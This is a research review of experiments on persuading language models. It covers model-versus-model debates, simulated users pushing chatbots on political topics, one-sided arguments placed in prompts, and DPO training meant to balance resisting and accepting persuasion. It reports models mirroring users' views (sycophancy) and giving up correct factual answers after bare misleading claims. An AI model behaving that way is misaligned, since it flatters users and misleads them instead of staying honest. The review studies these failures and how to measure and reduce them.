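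Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most effective persuaders in the main experiments, about 30% ahead of Claude 3 Haiku. Longer conversations produced larger shifts, though most of the change came in the first two arguments. Targets' relative susceptibility also depended on the number of turns. GPT-4o was among the more resistant after one argument on subjective claims, but in longer conversations it shifted more than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Haiku was the most susceptible.

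The two GPT models were more than 50% more resistant to misinformation than the next most resistant target, although GPT-4o had been fairly flexible on subjective claims. The persuaders were about as effective on misinformation as on subjective claims. How easily a target is persuaded on factual questions is therefore a poor guide to how easily it is persuaded on political ones.

Scores during a conversation could also be misleading, because on misinformation, targets often reported more agreement while talking than in their final decision. In one case, Claude 3 Haiku was supposed to persuade Llama 3.3 70B but gradually adopted the target's view. The target then reported agreement with this shared position, so its last score in the conversation suggested successful persuasion. The score fell sharply when the researchers restated the original claim.

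Two checks support the final scores on subjective claims. Annotators read 125 conversations, drawn from both sets of claims, and labeled each message as agree, disagree or neutral. Their labels matched the target's own score 76% of the time. When the target chose from a list of written positions at the end, its choice was on the same side as its score in at least 92% of cases for every model.

The starting scores are less reliable. Bozdag and colleagues asked each target model for its score five more times and compared the most common answer with the one it had given in the experiment. The two answers matched 75% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and only 16% of the time for the smaller Llama. The larger model's repeated answers hardly varied (average standard deviation 0.03), so random sampling can't explain most of its mismatches. The experimental setting probably changed its answer before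 any persuasion took place.

### A model in the user's place

The persuader can also pose as an ordinary user with an opinion. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had Claude Opus 4.6 play such users in Brazilian Portuguese conversations with 13 models. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that makes two of the models. The 38 topics included abortion, gun access, a wealth tax and the record of former president Jair Bolsonaro, along with scientific and philosophical questions. The target models were not given a persona.

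For each topic, the simulated user supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In one version, the user asked for the tested model's opinion and pressed harder over five exchanges. In the other, the user never asked for an opinion but argued for a side with growing force, or explored both sides if undecided. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then read the conversation and decided whether the tested model's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

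Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the claim when the user supported it and disagreeing when the user opposed it. The median model was sycophantic on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. They describe the increase as two- to threefold, but the median rose by a factor of about 1.6. The table shows results for nine of the models. Its last column gives the share of topics on which the model leaned the same way for at least two of the three users and never took the other side.

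| Model | Mirrors the user, when asked for an opinion | Mirrors the user, in debate | Keeps one position, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 90% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66% | 92% | 5% |
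| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 3% |

The verdicts on the debates should be treated with some caution, because the target never answered a neutral question about its view afterwards. The judge inferred the target's position from whether it had conceded, pushed back or stayed balanced. Some concessions are explicit. In a debate on abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user who favoured decriminalisation that it would "stop playing devil's advocate". Others may be more like the polite acknowledgements that GPT-4.1 counted as changes of stance in the debates with people.

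Results for single topics are also noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, they got the same verdict in 79%. Four judge models all agreed on 70% of another sample. This noise is unlikely to explain the large differences between models, but the result for a single topic could easily change on a second run.

### When the target gives way

To track the target's position through a conversation, Nogueira and colleagues sampled 300 conversations and had the judge assess each of the target's five replies. Of the 289 conversations with a full set of verdicts, only 31.5% kept the same verdict from the first reply to the fifth. In 26.6%, the target went from neutral or refusing to agreeing with the claim, and in 22.5% it went from neutral or refusing to disagreeing.

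Agreement here means agreement with the claim under discussion, such as "abortion should be decriminalised", but the user may have been arguing against that claim or undecided. A better measure of persuasion is how often the target started elsewhere and ended on the side of a committed user, which happened in 44% of conversations with committed users.

When users asked for an opinion, 22% of targets were on the user's side in their first reply and 71% in their fifth. When users argued, the figures were 41% and 78%. Debate had most of its extra effect immediately, while repeated questions changed the target's answers more slowly. A test that takes its baseline from the first reply would miss the immediate effect, because that reply comes after the user's opening argument.

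### How much the persuader's skill matters

Nogueira and colleagues also compared three persuaders of different ability: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Maritaca's small model Sabiazinho-4. They first tested 55 combinations of target and topic in which the target had stayed neutral with an undecided user. Opus brought the target to its side in 84% of the conversations, Haiku in 81% and Sabiazinho in 77%. The researchers then had each persuader argue against the target's position in 200 combinations where the target had favoured one side. Opus reversed the target's position in 71% of these, and the two smaller models in 59%.

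They conclude that a persuader's ability matters when the target already holds a position and hardly matters when it doesn't. The first claim is reasonably well supported, since the 12-point gap between Opus and Sabiazinho has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the conversations as independent. The 6-point gap for neutral targets has a similar standard error, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance, so stronger persuaders may have the same advantage in both situations.

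Even Sabiazinho, the weakest persuader, overturned well over half of the positions it argued against, which suggests that many targets give way without much skilled argument. The experiment has no condition in which the user only repeats "I disagree", so it can't show whether they need any argument at all.

### Arguing for a position the model already holds

The model doing the persuading also has a default position, and it may argue better when defending it. Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, in conversations with people, became more evasive in the role that probably went against its leaning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with debates between models. They were interested in debate as a way to supervise AI systems, which depends on a false position being harder to defend than a true one.

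Carro and colleagues asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the wording changed. Each pair of models then debated these questions, with each model arguing both sides and speaking three times. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner. The researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own position.

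This does not show that they argued better. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its own view evidently had a strong influence on the result. If the debaters tend to share that view, they will win more often when they defend their own position, even if their arguments are no better. Carro and colleagues had each debater argue both sides, which makes the overall ranking of the models fairer but does not remove this problem.

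Their second test suggests the opposite. GPT-5 compared arguments that each of the four models had written for and against its own position, without being told which was which. For all four, it more often judged the arguments against the writer's position to be clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one disagrees with may lead to more elaborate arguments, by analogy with the effort people put into lying, but they acknowledge that it's unclear whether this applies to models.

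However, a model's ratings are weak evidence of how persuasive an argument is. Bozdag and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of arguments that people had already ranked by their effect on readers, and it identified the more persuasive one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also found that most persuaders shifted their targets more when arguing for claims the persuader agreed with. This result has the same weakness as the debates, because a target may share the persuader's leanings and be easier to move in that direction.

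Carro and colleagues also found that the judge favoured the second speaker when one model spoke after the other in each round. The second speaker also spoke last in the debates of Rennard and colleagues, so the speaking order may explain some of the shifts there. When Carro and colleagues let the debaters choose a side, the debaters often switched to the judge's side after reading that the judge disagreed with them, but rarely abandoned their own position when they had no description of the judge. Models that are free to choose what to argue may therefore make few real attempts to change anyone's mind.

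### Which targets and positions resist

In Nogueira and colleagues' debates, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) were the hardest to persuade. Each of the three persuader models overturned only 6% to 27% of these models' positions, so their resistance was not due to one weak opponent. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, gave up every position that Opus argued against.

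A model that resists persuasion may still lack a stable view. On up to 21% of topics, Haiku 4.5 opposed the user in debate whichever side the user took, so its answer on those topics depended on the user as much as a sycophantic model's would.

Resistance to persuasion also doesn't depend simply on a model's maker or age. Claude 3 Haiku was the most susceptible target in the longer conversations run by Bozdag and colleagues, while its successor Haiku 4.5 mirrored users least in the Brazilian debates. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that susceptibility can change a lot between generations. When Bozdag and colleagues added four newer models, OpenAI's o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade. Yet the even newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sided with the user on most topics when the user argued. Training choices probably explain more of these differences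 than general ability does, though none of the experiments varied the training to test this.

The models' answers changed least on scientific questions. When users only asked for opinions, nearly all of the nine larger models said consistently that the Earth is round and that homeopathy doesn't work. Under sustained argument, some of them made concessions even on vaccines, climate change and evolution. Among political topics, answers on same-sex marriage were the most stable under direct questioning, with seven of the nine models supporting it or leaning that way. On euthanasia, online betting and veganism, almost all of them adopted the user's position even without a debate.

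Opus persuaded most committed targets as well as most neutral ones, so starting positions mattered less than one might expect. But the test classified a target as committed based on a single verdict from one conversation with an undecided user, so the commitment could be weak. Targets that reach the same verdict when the conversation is repeated several times might be considerably harder to persuade.

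The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and some already have successors that may behave quite differently.

### Who the target thinks it is talking to

A model wrote the arguments in all of these experiments, but the target wasn't necessarily told so. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the target was in an ordinary chat with a user who had strong convictions, so it had good reason to treat that user as a person. Geng and colleagues told their debaters that they were talking to "another agent", which suggests a machine but doesn't specify one.

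The results therefore measure the effect of text written by models, not the effect of identifying the speaker as a model. Such text may persuade because it is fluent and full of facts, or because the persuader doesn't tire or lose track of the argument. These advantages could work equally well if the persuader were presented as a person. A chatbot may also defer to the user's messages whether a person or a model writes them.

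None of these experiments showed a target the same messages labeled once as written by a person and once as written by a model. That comparison would isolate the effect of telling the target that the speaker is a model.

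## Written arguments placed in the prompt

Researchers can choose an argument in advance and place it in the prompt, so that every model reads the same words. In a live debate, the arguments vary because the persuader responds to what each target says, and the persuader may also succeed through persistence or friendliness. A fixed argument removes these influences, and researchers can reverse it or swap it for another to see how much its content matters. However, nobody answers the target's objections. The argument also usually appears in a user's message, so a model may still go along with it because the user seems to hold that view.

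### Arguments for and against a claim

In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) tested four models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each proposition, and Kaur checked them by hand. The models rated each proposition from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). In the single-turn version, the argument appeared in the same message as the question. In the multi-turn version, the model answered first, then received the argument and answered again. Kaur ran every test ten times with different wordings.

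The table gives the average rating across the propositions.

| Model | No argument | For, single-turn | Against, single-turn | For, multi-turn | Against, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 | 0.67 | −1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 | 0.46 | −0.54 |

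Most of the averages moved in the direction of the argument, by up to about one point. But DeepSeek-R1 became no more favourable after supporting arguments, and in the single-turn version Llama 3.2 moved towards agreement whichever side the argument took, which looks like a general drift. Comparing the ratings after supporting arguments with those after opposing ones removes any such drift, and the difference is still 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the model and version.

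The exact sizes are less certain. Kaur also reports how far, on average, the ratings of individual propositions moved, ignoring direction. This distance can't be smaller than the change in the overall average, but it is smaller in four of the sixteen comparisons. DeepSeek's averages are also identical in the two versions although its distances differ, so one of the tables may contain an error.

The prompt may have made the shifts larger. Kaur asked the models for "the correct opinion" on each statement because this produced fewer refusals than asking for their own opinion. The phrase implies there is a right answer, and the argument was the only evidence in the prompt. Loaded wording in an argument can also shift answers, separately from the argument's reasoning. *Framing the Narrative* reports that wording alone shifted the answers of open-weight models, by 1.22 points on average when a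 question contained a political assumption and by 0.88 points when it used a contested term.

In a further test, Kaur gave each model an argument against its first answer. The models rarely changed their answers on whether one's own race is superior or whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. They often reversed their answers on whether charity is better than social security and whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. Kaur attributes the firm answers to safety training, which is plausible for the claim about race. For the claim about businesses, the opposing argument may have been weak, since it is hard to make a good case for letting companies mislead people.

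### Lists of one-sided points

Unlike Kaur's study, *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) included a control condition with irrelevant arguments. The experiment used 30 questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, was a good event. Each question came with three to seven one-sentence points supporting one side, for a total of 132 points. Five open-weight models answered each question 50 times, and the study treated each model's majority answer as its position.

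In the list version, the points appeared together in a paragraph before the question. In the dialogue version, the prompt contained an invented conversation in which the model had agreed with each point in turn. Some prompts asked for a yes or no, and others for "I agree" or "I disagree". The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave the answer that the arguments supported. One question accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

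| Model | Yes/no: no arguments | Yes/no: list | Yes/no: dialogue | Agree: no arguments | Agree: list | Agree: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | 60 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 43 | 43 | 3 | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 40 | 43 | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 57 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Every model sided with the arguments more often after reading them, but usually still did so on fewer than half of the questions. Overall, models changed the most answers on political questions. Giving a model more points did not reliably lead to more change, and some models changed their answer after only three points.

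Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a plain list suits yes/no questions because they call for an impersonal judgment, while the dialogue suits agree/disagree questions because they call for a personal one. With agree/disagree questions, the dialogue did work better than the list for three of the five models, but it worked much worse for Mistral 7B.

The answer format could also completely hide the arguments' effect. When the prompt stated the conclusion, added "Right?" and required a yes or no answer, none of the models sided with the arguments on any question. Nearly all their answers were neutral, with or without arguments. With the original arguments, the majority answer from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 4B was never neutral in any other format, so the wording probably caused the neutral answers.

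### Relevant and irrelevant arguments

As a control, Cisneros-Velarde replaced each question's points with points about another question. This removed most of the effect in the larger models. With the yes/no list, relevant points increased GPT-OSS-120B's favourable answers by 47 percentage points, while points about another question in the same subject area increased them by 7, and points from a different area by 3.

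The evidence is weaker for the two smallest models, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that replacing the arguments with ones about other questions consistently reduced the effect. But in three of the four combinations of question and presentation, the reported increase for these models was identical when the arguments were about another question in the same area. In the yes/no dialogue, arguments from an unrelated area still increased Gemma's favourable answers by 10 percentage points, compared with 13 for relevant ones. The invented history of "yes" answers may have been enough to make the model answer "yes" again.

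Cisneros-Velarde also takes the control as evidence against sycophancy, but it is a weak test for sycophancy. A sycophantic model would also respond to a list of good things about the Great Schism and ignore a list about something else, because only the first list suggests which answer the user wants. The published example of the list version even states the conclusion ("Then, the Great Schism was a good religious event") before asking the question. A better control would keep that sentence and remove the reasons.

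### Arguments that changed people's minds

Neither experiment shows whether the same arguments would have persuaded people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) took its arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies in which both replies answered the same post but only one had earned a delta.

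Eight models read each post with one reply at a time. Each model was told that it had written the post and was asked whether the reply had changed its view. The model was playing a persona, so its verdict does not measure a change in its own stated position. Also, many of the posts were not about politics.

The models' verdicts matched the posters' only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50%. These kappa values therefore correspond to agreement on 54% to 59% of replies.

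The models were wrong about equally often, but in different ways. Chen and colleagues call a model *resistant* if it more often rejected replies that had persuaded the poster than accepted replies that hadn't, and *receptive* if it did the opposite. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4.7 were resistant. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were receptive, and the Gemini model accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors equally often, which the researchers call *neutral*. But it was by far the least consistent model. It gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies, so its balance may partly come from noise.

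These profiles depend on the role in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's view, all eight became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of replies to about 20%, although the posts and replies were the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is more inclined to concede when the argument is addressed to it directly, which would be a form of sycophancy. Roles also mattered in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026). Models playing a neutral social media user generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, while giving models left- and right-wing personas made their endorsements more polarised.

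A kappa below 0.2 seems very low, but it is hard to interpret without a human comparison. A delta records one person's reaction, and another reader with the same opinion might have found the other reply more convincing. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to judge the replies, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with the posters. The models agreed more with each other (0.190 to 0.548), which the researchers interpret as evidence that models share a way of judging arguments. The result supports that interpretation somewhat, but the models also had the same instructions about when to award a delta, while the posters each applied their own standards.

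### Which features persuade models and which persuade people

Chen and colleagues also estimated how features of a reply were related to its success. The table gives an odds ratio for each feature, adjusted for the other features. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with more persuasion, and a ratio below 1 means it was associated with less.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
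|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Bullet points and other formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

People and models both favoured longer replies with links. They differed most clearly on novelty, with people more often persuaded by replies that introduced new content and models by replies that stayed close to the post. Using "we" and "our" made replies less persuasive to models, with no clear effect on people. Definitive language made replies slightly more persuasive to people but made no clear difference to models.

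The odds ratios for formatting are almost the same for models and people, although Chen and colleagues describe it as something that models favour more. The result was statistically significant for models and narrowly missed the threshold for people, probably because the model estimate combined the verdicts of eight models and so was more certain. The length of a post can't by itself predict the human outcome, because each post appears equally often with a successful and an unsuccessful reply. The paper's finding that longer posts made the models much more resistant than the posters is therefore not a meaningful comparison.

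The researchers had GPT-5.1 label whether each reply appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, which included expertise, authoritative sources and personal experience. Replies that appealed only to emotion had persuaded 42% of posters, while the models accepted 24% of these replies on average. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 60 replies (1%) were purely emotional.

The evidence that models give more weight to credibility is also mixed. Roughly 900 replies combined appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, and these persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66% of the time. Credibility may not explain the difference, since the models may have accepted more replies in general and these replies also used logic and emotion. Replies that appealed only to credibility persuaded people and models about equally often, around 30% of the time, but there were only about a dozen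 of them.

An older experiment supports the finding on topical similarity but not the one on credibility. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 two web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage the model's answer followed. Adding a sentence saying the passage was about the question made models follow it considerably more often. Stylistic changes that people tend to find convincing, such as adding scientific references, had little effect or made models follow the passage less often.

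Wan and colleagues edited the passages directly, so their results are better evidence of what caused the change than the ChangeMyView results, where the replies with links may also have had better arguments. However, they tested much older models and instructed them to use only the information in the passages, so newer models may respond differently to references.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers followed. This is a problem for experiments like Chen and colleagues', which ask a model whether an argument has changed its view. Kaur instead asked the original question before and after the argument, which doesn't rely on the model to report its own reaction.

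### A climate sceptic in 2023

*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of what persuades models and what persuades people. One copy of Llama 2 70B played a climate change sceptic, and another, the convincer, wrote a single argument to change its mind. The sceptic replied, then had to answer yes or no to whether it now believed that climate change was real and caused by humans. The convincer's prompt told it to use one of nine approaches, such as giving factual knowledge, expressing trust, offering emotional support or showing admiration (which the researchers call *status*). The sceptic's prompt set how stubborn it should be. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each combination of approach and stubbornness.

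Against a moderately stubborn sceptic, only arguments that conveyed trust or support succeeded more than half the time. Arguments that conveyed status came third, at about 40%, and those that conveyed knowledge came fourth. Knowledge was notably less effective against the most stubborn sceptic.

The researchers then showed pairs of arguments to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and asked which was more convincing. People found the knowledge arguments by far the most convincing, and trust, support and status also ranked above the other approaches. People and the model therefore broadly agreed on the top four approaches but not on their order.

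The two rankings differ partly because the sceptic reported a change of view, while people judged which argument seemed more convincing without having to change their own minds. People also saw only arguments that had already persuaded the model, so they never judged any factual arguments that failed, and there may have been many. The model's persona may matter too, because Llama 2 would probably have affirmed climate change before the prompt told it to be a sceptic. A warm message could have made it more likely to drop the role without containing any new reason to believe in climate change.

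Length is another possible explanation. The more successful approaches also produced longer arguments, and Chen and colleagues found that longer replies persuaded both people and models. Neither experiment included versions of the arguments edited to the same length with their content unchanged.

### Emotional appeals in live debates

Purely emotional replies on ChangeMyView had a weak effect, which seems to conflict with the debates run by Jiang and colleagues. In those debates, GPT-4o shifted about equally often after logical appeals, emotional appeals and personal stories. Emotional approaches also worked on GPT-5 in the conversations run by Geng and colleagues, where it changed 65.7% of its answers when the persuader used empathy, not far below the rate when the persuader used facts.

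Part of the conflict comes from how the appeals are labeled. Chen and colleagues counted personal experience as a source of credibility, so the success of personal stories in live debates fits their finding that models respond to credibility. Emotional appeals in a debate also usually come with reasons. The 24% acceptance rate is only for replies that appealed to emotion alone, whereas a message in the live debates could count as both emotional and logical. On ChangeMyView too, models far more often accepted replies that combined emotion with logic and credibility.

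The threshold for counting a change also differed. GPT-4.1 could label a sympathetic remark as a shift, but the ChangeMyView prompt required a total or substantial change of position. An emotional message might often soften a model's tone without changing its view. In a live debate, the model also has to respond to the person, and GPT-4o was allowed to change its stance.

The experiments also used different topics and mostly different models, so they don't show which of these differences matters most. Researchers could test this by taking emotional messages from live debates, giving the same model each message on its own, and repeating the original question in both settings.

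## Disagreements with a right answer, and training models to resist

On a factual question, researchers can score a change of answer as an improvement or an error. Rolls-Royce bought Bentley in 1931, for example, so a model that changes its answer from 1931 to 1998 has made an error.

Persuasion is *corrective* when it argues for the right answer to a model that has the wrong one, and *misleading* when it argues for a wrong answer to a model that has the right one. A test needs both kinds to identify good judgment, because a gullible model gives in to both and a stubborn model gives in to neither.

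### Accepting corrections and resisting errors

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and safety. The knowledge questions covered professional subjects such as law and health, and the right answer to each safety question was the safe one. After a model answered, the researchers sent it three messages, one at a time, arguing for a different answer. The messages were corrective if the model's first answer was wrong and misleading if it was right. The researchers asked the question again after each message but did not keep these checks in the conversation.

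GPT-4o answered 56% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27% after misleading persuasion. Tan and colleagues describe this as keeping its correct answer in 27% of cases, but that is a share of all the questions. GPT-4o kept 49% of its correct answers, and it accepted 85% of corrections. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99% of corrections but kept only 3% of its correct answers, so it was agreeing with almost everything.

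GPT-4o accepted corrections more often than misleading messages, but this doesn't prove that it recognised the better arguments. The two kinds of message concerned different questions, and a model is probably less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The experiment also included a control that the political debates lacked, in which the persuader claimed that a wrong answer was correct and gave no reasons. Across both types of question, this overturned 76% of right answers from the seven small open-weight models, compared with 73% for logical arguments and 74% for evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the bare claim overturned 32% and evidence 41%. When models gave in, they therefore mostly needed no argument, though the two stronger models responded somewhat to reasons. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the share of cases that need no argument could be different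 on political questions.

### When two models disagree

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single exchange with another model changes the probability of an answer. It tested seven open-weight models on three tasks, each with two possible answers: whether a statement is positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question is yes or no, and whether a remark is sarcastic or literal. Each model answered every item ten times on its own and gave short explanations. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them both answers with their explanations and asked it again ten times.

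Suppose a target always calls a remark literal on its own, but calls it sarcastic in eight of the ten runs after reading the persuader's explanation. The probability of "sarcastic" has risen from 0 to 0.8, so the influence score is 0.8. The maximum score is 1. The researchers recorded movement towards and away from the persuader separately so that the two wouldn't cancel out.

Most pairings of the four largest models scored above 0.5. Models that answered more consistently tended to be easier to persuade. Across models and tasks, the rank correlation between consistency and susceptibility was 0.61, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. Gemma 3 27B gave identical answers in all ten runs for 98% of the sarcasm items and was the most easily persuaded target on all three tasks, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed answers on 58% of the sarcasm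 items and had the lowest score on that task, 0.28.

This is good evidence that consistency doesn't protect a model from persuasion, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model easier to persuade, because the correlation comes from only four models. A model may be consistent partly because it falls back on a default answer. Gemma probably did this with the sarcasm items, since it gave one of the two labels every time to 92% of them, although the true labels were nearly balanced. The same could happen with political questions, so a small spread between repeated answers doesn't show that a position is firm, though it does make a baseline easier to measure.

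Model size did not predict the results either. Larger models were more persuasive on average than smaller ones from the same family, but mostly because of runs in which they argued with copies of themselves. When a large model argued with a small one, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones, but the small Qwen model was less persuasive.

Average scores varied more across targets (standard deviation 0.19) than across persuaders (0.10), which is a good reason to keep the target the same when comparing human persuaders with models. However, the persuaders' explanations were short, which left little room to show skill. On the sarcasm task, GPT-OSS averaged 23 words per explanation and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 7. Persuaders that differed more in ability, or had longer to argue, might have affected scores more.

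A target's susceptibility could also depend heavily on the prompt. On the sarcasm task, Llama 3.3 70B had little success persuading Qwen 2.5 72B, scoring 0.13. The score rose to 0.76 when Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's own earlier answer from the prompt, so much of Qwen's apparent resistance came from having that answer there. With the roles reversed, removing Llama's earlier answer made no difference to the score.

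In another test, the researchers presented the target's answer and explanation as the persuader's, and vice versa. GPT-OSS's explanations had influenced Llama with a score of 0.58, but Llama's own explanations, presented as GPT-OSS's, scored only 0.43. The content of an explanation therefore seems to have influenced Llama more than its supposed source. Laustsen and colleagues credit GPT-OSS with better reasoning, but its explanations were also about three times as long.

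The exchanges improved accuracy against the true labels most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced it on positive and negative statements, the easiest. A large shift is therefore not necessarily a failure, because a model with little basis for its first answer may improve by changing it.

### Reasoning before answering

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning, often called *thinking*, before they answer. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how thinking affects both the persuader and the target. They used seven models, three of which could run with thinking on or off. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a wrong answer after the target had answered correctly.

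Turning on the target model's thinking mode reduced the rate of successful persuasion by an average of 7.8% when the target received only the persuader's message, and by 29.7% when it also received the persuader's reasoning. Asking models without a thinking mode to think step by step reduced the rate slightly.

Turning on thinking had mixed effects for persuaders, but sharing the reasoning with the target made them more persuasive. In one comparison, it raised the success rate from 46% to 66%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the logical coherence of the reasoning, but length seems to explain most of it, because meaningless filler of the same length produced about four fifths of the gain, raising the rate to 62%. Reasoning taken from another model reduced the rate to 32%, so mismatched content can make persuaders less successful.

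More capable targets were harder to persuade, while the persuader's ability made little difference. This agrees with the finding that the target matters more than the persuader, although here the target's ability did help predict the result.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models yielded more easily on subjective claims than on factual questions, but their test for yielding was easier to meet on subjective claims. To count as yielding, a model that supported or opposed a subjective claim only had to move to neutral, whereas on a factual question it had to adopt one particular wrong answer. This may be why Bozdag and colleagues, who used the same scale for both, found little difference.

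The factual questions involved only misleading persuasion, so the experiment can't show whether thinking makes a model better at judging arguments or just less likely to change its answer. The same problem affects a defensive prompt that Zhao and colleagues tested, which told targets to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. It reduced successful persuasion, but might also have made the models reject corrections.

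### Training with pairs of replies

Developers can try to build better judgment into the model itself through *preference optimisation*. They take a conversation, write or generate two possible next replies, and mark one as better. Training then makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. Imitation training, by contrast, only gives the model replies to copy.

The experiments below mainly use a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights to reduce

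−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here *x* is the conversation so far, y₊ is the better reply and y₋ is the worse one. The original model gives a reply with probability π₀, and the model in training gives it with probability π. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model drifts from the original. The expression gets smaller as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

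With this method, the model learns whatever pattern the pairs share. If the better reply in every pair rejects the other party's claim, the model can do well in training by rejecting every claim.

### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to prevent this by rewarding both resistance and acceptance. Their method, *persuasion-balanced training*, has four steps:

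1. Two small models answer a trivia question separately and then discuss it. At each turn, the researchers generate several replies by giving the model different instructions, such as to appeal to logic or emotion, or to accept or resist the other's answer. The conversation branches into a tree.
2. Each reply *y* receives a score, s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′). It gets one point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies y′ that directly follow it.
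3. The researchers compare alternative replies at the same point in the conversation and mark the one with the higher score as better.
4. They balance the pairs that reward resistance with pairs that reward acceptance. The model first learns to imitate the better replies and then trains on the pairs with DPO.

One question is which singer recorded three James Bond themes. The right answer is Shirley Bassey, but one model suggests Paul McCartney. In the researchers' example, a reply that sticks with Bassey gets one point for being right and two more for the correct replies that follow it, while a reply that accepts McCartney gets none.

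The table shows how often two Llama 3.1 models gave the right answer under each kind of persuasion, in per cent.

| Model and training | Misleading persuasion | Corrective persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 27 | 59 |
| 8B, accept-only | 28 | 57 |
| 8B, resist-only | 55 | 19 |
| 8B, balanced | 62 | 60 |
| 70B, no extra training | 55 | 62 |
| 70B, accept-only | 42 | 66 |
| 70B, resist-only | 51 | 14 |
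| 70B, balanced | 80 | 69 |

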